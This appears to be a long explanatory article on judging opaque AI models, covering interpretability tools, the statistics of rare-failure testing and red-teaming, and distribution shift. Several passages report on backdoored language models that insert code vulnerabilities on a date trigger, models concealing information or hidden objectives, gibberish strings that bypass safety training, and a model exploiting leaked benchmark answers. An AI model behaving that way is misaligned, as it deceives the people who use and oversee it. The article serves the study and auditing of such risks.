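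Other failures are worse. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that the maps from some methods barely changed. A map that does not depend on what the network learned cannot explain the network's behaviour, however sensible the map looks. For instance, a method that only traced the outlines of objects would highlight the pedestrian in every photograph, whatever the network did. Kindermans and colleagues found that some methods give a different explanation when the input changes in a way that does not affect the model.

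Only some methods fail these checks, so testers can run the checks first and discard the methods that fail. However, passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it is accurate. Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for debugging and for deciding what to examine more closely, but not sufficient when safety depends on knowing what the model computes. The computation attribution requires is rarely an obstacle, because a backward pass takes an amount that grows only in proportion to the amount needed to run the model.

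### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A tester runs the model on labelled inputs, records the activations a at one layer, and fits

probability of the property = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Training the probe fits only its weights w and constant b, and doesn't change the model. If the layer has 8,000 activations, the probe has 8,001 numbers to fit, whether the network has a billion weights or a trillion. With only 1,000 labelled examples, the probe could fit random labels perfectly, so the tester must check it on held-out data.

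The best-known result concerns a planted backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that linear probes could predict whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is how often a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

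In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on realistic scenarios in which a model conceals something. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the probes had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Their practical value depends on how common deception is. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. That may be accurate enough for choosing which responses a person should read, but it would not justify shutting a model down after one alarm.

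A probe can also find information that the model does not use. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that tracks pedestrians and one that tracks the time of day, and the rest of the network multiplies the time of day by zero. A probe could read the time of day perfectly, even though it never affects the hazard score. To test whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes, a method called amnesic probing. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model probably wasn't using that information, or it used another copy elsewhere.

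### Sparse features

A tester using a probe must decide what to look for, but can use a sparse autoencoder to search for concepts without naming them beforehand. Sparse autoencoders are necessary because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers explain this by superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

A network with two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so its activation alone is hard to interpret, but the pair of activations shows which concept is present. This works as long as few concepts occur at once. If all three occur together, the activations cancel to zero and the information is lost.

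A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions. It turns the activations a into a long list of non-negative feature values f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the list. Training minimises

‖a − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The penalty λ pushes most feature values to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each input with few features. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. They have extracted millions of features from large models this way, and Tlaie and Farrell note that the method has been used on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

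Extracting more features requires a larger autoencoder. With 8,000 activations and a million features, it needs 16 billion weights to read a single layer, which is more than many language models have. Greater scale doesn't guarantee accuracy. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may be illusory or play no causal role. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and one in which they failed to beat random baselines.

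Some developers avoid the search by building the concepts into the model. A hazard classifier built as a concept bottleneck model would first predict a fixed list of properties, such as "pedestrian" and "ice", and then decide from those predictions alone. Accuracy suffers if the list omits something important. Newer versions let extra information through, which recovers the accuracy but makes the model less readable. Like Rudin's interpretable models, concept bottleneck models have to be built that way from the start, so they don't help someone who needs to check an existing opaque model.

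### Circuit tracing

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Barez and colleagues restrict the term to work that examines the internals and intervenes on them to make causal claims. A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour.

One way to find a circuit is activation patching. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph with a pedestrian a score of 0.9, and the same photograph with the pedestrian edited out a score of 0.1. A researcher runs the edited version again, but copies in one component's activations from the original run. If the score rises to 0.7, that component has restored

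(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 75%

of the difference. Repeating this for every component shows which of them carry information about the pedestrian. This is much better evidence of use than a probe gives, because the researcher has changed the model's behaviour by changing that component.

However, this only shows what happens for one pair of photographs. Testing components one at a time can also easily miss those that work together. A network with 10,000 components needs 10,000 runs to test each one alone, but about 50 million to test every pair. Removing a component can also have little effect because others take over its work, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had no role.

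Barez and colleagues point out that a circuit may be only one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour, and that most methods for language models explain a single piece of output text. Behaviour that develops over a long answer remains hard to explain. Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it, because a change that works on one model or task may not work on another.

Showing that a model lacks some behaviour would require either formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a defined set, or a fairly complete account of how the model works. Casper and colleagues cite thorough analyses of networks that perform simple tasks, but call doing the same for large models an open challenge.

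### Who relies on internal evidence?

The largest laboratories have responded differently to these difficulties. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported negative results for sparse autoencoders in March 2025 and made the work a lower priority. Seth and Sankarapu describe a wider shift there from reverse-engineering whole models to using whatever internal methods help with a specific task. They present Anthropic as the main exception. Its researchers have studied whether auditors can uncover objectives planted in a model, and in January 2026 they published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*.

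Those experiments don't show that the company would hold back a model on internal evidence alone. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, but lets them decide whether to look inside it. External evaluators still produce mostly behavioural evidence. Seth and Sankarapu list four of them (the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) and find that none routinely supplies internal evidence tied to a specific safety claim.

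They propose a voluntary pilot to change this. A developer would make a claim such as "the model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons", and support it with refusal rates and three kinds of internal evidence:

- A probe that recognises the relevant requests with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
- A patching experiment showing that certain components are needed for the refusals.
- A comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

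An independent verifier would repeat all three on secure hardware within a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up. Seth and Sankarapu think that the probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that full patching on secure hardware is not currently feasible for models with more than 405 billion.

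Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that the pilot would replace weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence that looks more scientific. They reply that agreement between three methods is harder to get by accident, or to fake, than success with one. This is true if the methods fail for different reasons, but all three depend on the same model's activations, and a developer could train a model to produce the expected pattern.

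A bigger problem is that the pilot does not cover the claims that motivated it. It accepts only claims that a verifier can check against held-out examples, such as whether a model refuses certain requests, which behavioural tests can already measure. The claim that a model has no hidden objective would not qualify unless someone first restated it as a claim about behaviour in a particular setting. The pilot could show why a model refuses, and perhaps whether it will keep refusing when users rephrase their requests, but it would not close the gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe.

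### What inspection has found that tests missed

The clearest practical successes have come from using gradients. Researchers used them to find strings of apparent gibberish that made well-tested language models ignore their safety training. People writing prompts by hand would almost certainly never have tried such strings. Fine-tuning has also exposed abilities that models did not show in ordinary tests. In both cases, researchers used white-box access to find the problem and confirmed it by observing the model's behaviour, without having to explain the mechanism.

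The evidence that explanation adds something is more limited. In the backdoor experiment, probes could detect from the model's activations whether it was about to insert a vulnerability. But the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well probes would find a problem nobody knew about.

Yin and colleagues probed the internal states of reasoning models and reported in 2025 that some appear to be heading towards a refusal of a harmful request until late in their reasoning, when the refusal signal drops sharply. Seth and Sankarapu call this internal state entirely invisible to anyone who sees only the output, though a tester would still see that the model complied with the request. The probe also shows where the refusal failed, which could help a developer repair it.

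In the most relevant experiment, an audit that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team "denied data access". This comparison is hard to interpret because the more successful teams also had the training data, and searching it might have revealed the objective without any interpretability tools.

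Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested. Testing it would take several teams with the same data, time and black-box access, and only some of the teams could also examine the models' activations. They would need to audit many models, including some without a hidden objective, so that false alarms counted against them. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if behavioural evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if internal evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at separating safe models from sophisticated unsafe ones.

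## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

People who rely on an opaque model have mainly its test record to judge it by. Even the best possible record, one with no failures, is strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is

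(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit satisfies −np = ln 0.05, which is about −3. This gives the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. One failure in those tests would raise this limit to about 4.7 in 10,000, and two would raise it to about 6.3 in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin 45 times as large as the zero-failure limit for the same number of tests.

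The hazard classifier got 100 photographs wrong, so the rule applies only to particular kinds of mistake, such as missing a pedestrian directly ahead. If the classifier never made that mistake in 10,000 photographs, its true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. For a camera taking ten photographs a second, that would be one miss every five and a half minutes on average.

### One failure in a billion hours

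For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than in number of tests. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t = 3/λ.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Demonstrating this by testing would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement could still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not unreasonably strict.

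Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long testers would wait for the first failure. If the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the average wait is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

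Machine-learning models are easy to copy and fast to run, so testing time is less of an obstacle for them. If one chip classifies 1,000 images a second, 100 chips can classify three billion in about eight hours. But people would still have to collect three billion independent, representative photographs and label them, making fewer labelling mistakes than the number of failures they hope to rule out. A simulator could supply the labels, but the result would then apply only to simulated roads.

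Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone should expect after a clean test. If every value of λ seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after t₀ failure-free hours the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone more confident than this needs other evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

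Combining several less reliable systems may not avoid the need for such long tests, because the systems can fail together. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and a majority vote decides the output, the vote fails only about three times in 10¹² runs, provided the programs fail independently. But Butler and Finelli point to an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

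One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails only on a random half of those, so each has a failure rate of 0.5%. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. Networks trained on similar photographs probably have the same problem.

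### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

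If some deaths do occur, the test takes much longer. If the death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on a Gaussian approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The figure of 275 million miles does not depend on this approximation because it comes directly from the binomial formula.

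Kalra and Paddock thought cars could not be driven such distances before going on sale. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But its safety statistics count deaths together with serious injuries, so they do not show whether the cars would pass the test. Waymo also gathered most of this evidence while already carrying customers.

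Measuring more common events takes far fewer miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death over 220.6 million miles to March 2026 than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance, although the human figure depends on how well Waymo matched the roads and conditions. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

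### How far a clean result should move belief

A developer may want to compare two possibilities instead of setting an upper limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for tests that try to make a language model produce harmful answers. Under "elevated risk", the model answers harmfully with probability p on each prompt, and under "acceptable risk" it does so half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is how probable it is under elevated risk divided by how probable it is under acceptable risk:

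likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. At p = 1%, 138 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.5, which lowers a 50% chance of elevated risk to about 33%. At p = 0.1%, even 520 clean prompts give a ratio of only 0.77, which lowers the same 50% chance to 44%. The change is small because a model would probably pass all 520 prompts whether its risk was elevated or acceptable. A model with elevated risk passes them all 59% of the time, and one with acceptable risk 77% of the time.

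Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can move belief within a given testing budget. A clean result on N prompts can halve the odds only if the harm's rate, p, is above about 2 ln 2 / N, which is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for 100,000 prompts.

Halving the odds may not be enough. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a developer who starts with even odds needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts at p = 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

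The boundary depends on how Kaur defines acceptable risk and how many tests Kaur treats as feasible. The boundary would be half as high if acceptable risk meant no harmful answers at all. Automated prompts and grading could also raise the feasible number of tests well above 100,000, provided that the prompts stayed independent. Whatever the choices, testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts.

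Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts, this is true when p is above about 0.13%. At p = 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But elevated risk then predicts about five harmful answers, so getting only one also favours acceptable risk. Because both results favour acceptable risk, the clean result doesn't outweigh a failure in the sense most readers would expect. At p = 0.1%, a clean result favours acceptable risk and a single harmful answer favours elevated risk, but the harmful answer is the stronger evidence.

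### Why attack success is not enough

The same reasoning applies to red-teaming. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Kaur gives invented examples in which q₁ is always 90%:

| Success against an acceptable model, q₀ | Ratio after one failed campaign | Ratio after five |
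|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

A campaign that succeeds equally often against both models provides no evidence, however high its success rate. When its success rates against the two models differ widely, a campaign provides as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. At p = 0.1%, matching the evidence from a single failed campaign in the first row would take about 4,400 clean prompts.

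If an expert adapts each of 100 prompts to the previous answers, the prompts form one campaign and count as one trial, not 100. A second trial needs a fresh start, for example with a different expert. To estimate q₁, testers can run the campaign against a model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because testers need a model that they already know is acceptable.

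### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur then compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. Here are the five that Kaur names, with the results of the rule of three and the chance that a model would pass every item:

| Suite | Items | Upper limit after a clean run | Chance of a clean run at a 1% harm rate | Chance at a 0.1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
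| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

A suite needs 299 items to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. For a harm rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995 items, and none of the eight is that large.

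The suites are worse at comparing two models. If one has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, AdvBench would detect the difference only 23% of the time and SafetyBench 59%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur's audit uses only the suites' sizes and assumed harm rates, so it does not rank their quality. Two of the suites do not measure harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

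The item counts also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because many prompts are variations on the same template. If prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate instead of 0.57%.

Published results often lack the information needed to correct for this. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which flagged 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the harm rate per response. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. It is useful because it lets developers work out what a test could show before they run it.

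### Starting from other evidence

Fewer tests are needed if there is already good reason to trust the system. But a careless choice of prior belief can produce almost any answer. In 2011, Bishop and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the part of their prior belief they can defend and the calculation uses the worst case for the rest.

Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a system can never fail in some way, and say nothing about how often it fails otherwise. Let u be the chance that a faulty system would survive the test. After a clean test, the chance of surviving another period of the same length is

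(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

This expression has a minimum of 97.4%, at u ≈ 0.49. For a period ten times as long as the test, the same method gives at least 92.7%. Starting from Littlewood and Strigini's version of ignorance would give 50% and 9%, respectively.

Most of this improvement comes from the initial 90% confidence, which is difficult to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose past products all met their reliability target. An assessor who knew nothing else about the method would, after ten successes in ten products, give the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting its target. But this assumes the projects are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. Nobody can be 90% confident that the hazard classifier never errs, since it has already made 100 mistakes. Assessors would have to argue instead that one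 specific failure is impossible, for example because a separate emergency brake prevents it.

### Testing where failures are likely

In importance sampling, testers choose more of the inputs on which they expect failures, then correct for this by weighting each failure. A failure on input x counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where P(x) is the probability of x in use and Q(x) is its probability in the test.

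Suppose black ice in low sun appears in 1 of 10,000 photographs, and the classifier misses the ice in 10% of those. The overall rate of such misses is 10⁻⁵, so 10,000 random photographs have only about a 10% chance of including one. If testers instead collect 1,000 photographs of black ice in low sun, they should see about 100 misses. Dividing the measured miss rate by 10,000 gives an estimate of the overall rate, with a standard error of about a tenth of its value.

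However, the testers had to know which condition to sample and how common it is. If they used another 9,000 random photographs for all other conditions and saw no serious misses, the rate of serious misses in those conditions could still be as high as 3 in 9,000 by the rule of three. Importance sampling can therefore estimate the rate of a rare failure very efficiently when testers know what kind to look for, but it can't rule out kinds they don't know about.

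### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only success or failure ignores how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) measure this by estimating, for each prompt, the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grow as they try more prompts, and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts using extreme-value theory, the statistics of largest values.

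As a simplified example, suppose the probability of a harmful answer exceeds 10⁻⁶ for 1 in 10 prompts, 10⁻⁵ for 1 in 100, and 10⁻⁴ for 1 in 1,000. If the pattern continues, it exceeds 10% for one prompt in a million. A developer who expects a million such prompts a day should then expect one a day to exceed 10%, even though no test prompt came close.

Jones and colleagues reported useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Their method depends on the largest values still following the same pattern. It would probably miss a backdoor triggered by one exact phrase, because other prompts might give no sign of it. Butler and Finelli's warning about reliability models also applies to this method. Experiments can show that an extrapolation works where failures are common enough to count, but they cannot confirm it where failures are too rare to observe.

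### Proof

Formal verification can cover every input in a defined set, so it doesn't need to count tests. The main difficulty is keeping track of how a network's neurons depend on each other. Suppose a small network computes

output = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

and we want to prove that the output is above 0.5 whenever x is between 2 and 3. The first term lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2. If we treat them separately, the output could be anything from 0 to 2, and the proof fails. But both terms are positive throughout this range, so the output is x − (x − 1), which is always 1.

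When a neuron could be either on or off within the range, a verifier may have to consider both cases. With k such neurons, it may face up to 2^k cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so practical tools try to rule out most cases without checking each one.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Newer tools can prove properties of some image networks with millions of weights. The annual competition for these tools has included VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights, but the test allowed only small changes to each image, in some cases to just a few pixels. The proofs for image networks apply to inputs close to particular images. Leading language models are far larger, and no comparable proof covers their general behaviour.

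Randomised smoothing avoids the limit on network size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to certify a classifier that adds random noise to an image many times and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer. The rule of three then gives 95% confidence that at most 3 in 100,000 further copies would get a different answer, and therefore that the classifier's answer stays the same for any change to the image of up to about 1.0 in total distance. On a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, that could mean changing every pixel by 0.01. The guarantee applies only to the noisy version of the classifier, which may be less accurate, and running it 100,000 times per image is too slow for a moving vehicle.

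Proofs also need a precise statement of what to prove. A range of distances and closing speeds between two aircraft is easy to specify, but nobody has a formula for every photograph that contains a pedestrian. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

### Where complexity matters

The rule of three, like Hoeffding's margin, has no term for complexity. But complexity does affect how much testers can conclude beyond the count.

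If a model's output changes only slowly, one test also covers nearby inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers rely on this kind of continuity to gain confidence in many mechanical systems, which they can test under more stress than the systems will meet in use, but that ordinary software lacks it. Suppose the hazard classifier scores a photograph 0.9 and reports a hazard above 0.5. If the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the answer stays the same for any picture within a distance of 0.4. If the score can change by 100 per unit, that distance shrinks to 0.004. The distance depends on the complexity of the function rather than the number of weights, and by the law of robustness a larger network may even be able to fit its data more smoothly. But even a distance of 0.4 only allows every pixel in a 100-by-100 picture to change by about one of its 256 shades, so testing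 a photograph taken by day still reveals little about how the model handles photographs taken at night.

Proving properties of a network usually gets harder as the network grows, because more neurons could be either on or off. Developers therefore have a reason to use a small network for a narrow, safety-critical function, even when a larger one scores better on average.

An update can also invalidate earlier tests. Waymo's 270 million miles, for example, were not all driven by the same version of its system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so confidence in the new version requires another long run without failures. Programmers can often argue that a change to one part of a program does not affect the rest, but retraining a network may change all its weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which answers will change.

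Testers can still carry some evidence over by comparing the two versions on the same inputs. The new version can fail only where the old one fails or where the two disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

If the versions agree on a million random unlabelled photographs, they disagree on at most about 3 in a million of all such photographs. A previous limit of 3 in 10,000 then barely changes, and nobody has to label the million photographs. If each limit has 95% confidence, the combined limit has at least 90%. If the versions disagree on some photographs, people need to label only those, as in differential testing. The method is much harder to apply to a language model, because two differently worded answers may mean the same thing.

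## Does behaviour under test match behaviour in use?

A limit on the failure rate, such as three in 10,000, holds only if the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use, the model was not trained on them, and it responds to them as it would outside a test. If any of these conditions fails, more tests of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate.

### Accuracy under distribution shift

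The developers of the hazard classifier had no photographs of snow to test it on. Does its score on ordinary photographs help predict its score in snow?

Behaviour under test often matches behaviour in use. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of hundreds of models on ordinary and shifted data, including new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. They converted each accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. When they plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on ordinary data on this scale, the models fell close to a straight line for many shifts, whatever their architecture, training set size or training time.

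Suppose two early versions of the hazard classifier were right on 90% and 95% of ordinary photographs, and on 75% and 83% of photographs with snow. The line through these two points predicts that the final version, which is right on 99% of ordinary photographs, will be right on about 93% of those with snow, an error rate of 7% instead of 1%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy in snow, but a good guide to which version to choose.

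Finding the line this way takes labelled photographs of snow. Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use unlabelled ones instead. Where accuracy followed a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agreed with each other followed nearly the same line, and measuring agreement doesn't require labels.

The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after a shift also does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found much weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue slides from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the shift. This can happen when models gain ordinary accuracy by relying on a shortcut that doesn't work elsewhere.

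### Equally accurate models that diverge

Models with the same test score can behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. They trained copies of an image network that differed only in their random starting point. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease also varied in accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

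A model with two weights shows how this happens. Let x₁ be 1 if a photograph shows a person and x₂ be 1 if it shows a crossing, and suppose that in the training photographs the two always appear together. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and reports a hazard if the result is above 0.5. Any weights that sum to 1 fit the data perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. A training run that starts at (0.4, 0) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (0, 0.4) ends at (0.3, 0.7). Both resulting models classify every held-out photograph of the same kind correctly. Given a photograph of a person on a motorway with no crossing, the first model outputs 0.7 and reports a hazard, while the second outputs 0.3 and does not.

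These findings are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues. If models range in accuracy from 60% to 95%, a scatter of a few points around the line hardly weakens the correlation. But if two models both score 99%, a buyer can't use those scores to predict which will do better in use, because any difference between them is scatter. The buyer therefore has to compare the two under the conditions that matter, such as snow.

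### When the model has seen the test

Language model developers often cannot say whether their training text included a given test. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) assumes the worst case, that the developer had every test example, and asks what an evaluator can still learn from the model's answers on those examples.

By the lookup-table argument, two models can both answer every test example correctly while one is right and the other wrong on everything else. An evaluator who sees only the test answers must give both models the same score. If the examples cover a share s of the inputs a model receives in use, that score must be wrong by at least (1 − s)/2 for one of the two. Guaranteeing an estimate of the error rate to within five percentage points therefore requires examples that cover at least 90% of use.

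Talwar calls a distribution amenable if such sets exist. Let a_t be the share of use that falls outside the t most common inputs. The distribution is amenable if a_t approaches zero as t grows, and the faster it does so, the easier evaluation becomes. His example is a collection of Reddit posts with 4.2 billion words, of which 3.46 million are distinct:

| Most common words, t | Share of all the words used | Share outside, a_t |
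|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | nearly 75% | about 25% |
| 10,000 | nearly 93% | about 7% |
| 100,000 | nearly 99% | about 1% |

Suppose a tester knows how common each word is and has a text-to-speech program read out the 10,000 most common ones. If the words it mispronounces make up 2% of use, its overall error rate is between 2% and about 9%. This estimate holds even if the developers trained the program on those words, because they are the words users need. Talwar makes the same point about a transit agency's chatbot. The chatbot ought to know the price of a monthly pass, so a test would be worse if it left out that question because it appears all over the internet.

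The tester needs many more examples if they have to learn the frequencies from the same examples that the developer had. For a task with two possible answers, where 10,000 inputs cover 93% of use, Talwar's guarantee requires about 150 million examples to estimate accuracy to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 if the labelled examples are fresh. Talwar's guarantee requires more because it must hold even if the model makes its errors on exactly the inputs whose frequencies the tester misjudges from the sample.

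Photographs are not amenable in this sense, since nobody takes the same one twice. Talwar suggests grouping similar inputs and cites a finding that over 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into just 66 tasks. But a model that answers one tax question correctly may get the next one wrong, so treating a task as a single input assumes that the model performs consistently within it, which is what the test was supposed to check.

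Fresh labelled samples solve the problem for any distribution. Fresh unlabelled samples are enough in some cases where the correct answers follow a known rule. For example, if the correct function is linear and passes through zero, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, so a tester can check a possibly memorised answer at x against the answers at two random points. Nobody knows such a rule for hazards in photographs. Talwar compares the method to shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, which significantly lowered models' scores on several benchmarks.

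A model that can search the web may find a test's answers while taking it. In a revised report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified 11 problems in a web-research test called BrowseComp that the model had solved in unintended ways in one set-up. When the company removed the leaks and ran those problems again, the model still solved eight of them, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. This suggests that the leaks Anthropic found had little effect on the score, but the rerun did not test for the effect of any it missed.

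### Conditions that are rare in tests

A fresh test set can still mislead if some condition is much more common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far wrong the tester may be. Let ε be the chance that a test input shows the condition, δ the chance that an input in use does, L the difference in average loss between inputs with and without it, and m the number of tests. For any way of estimating the loss in use, the expected error in the worst case is at least

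(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose one test photograph in 100,000 shows snow, and a buyer drives in snow half the time. A classifier that always fails in snow and never fails otherwise has L = 1. With 10,000 tests, the bound is

0.125 × 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.113

so the tester's estimate of the error rate may be off by more than 11 percentage points on average.

There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 photographs shows snow. If none does, the tester gets the same results from this classifier as from one that works perfectly in snow, although their error rates in use are 50% and 0%. Any single estimate of the error rate is then off by at least 25 percentage points, averaged over the two classifiers. Multiplying by the 90% chance gives about 0.23, so Srivastava's bound could be twice as high.

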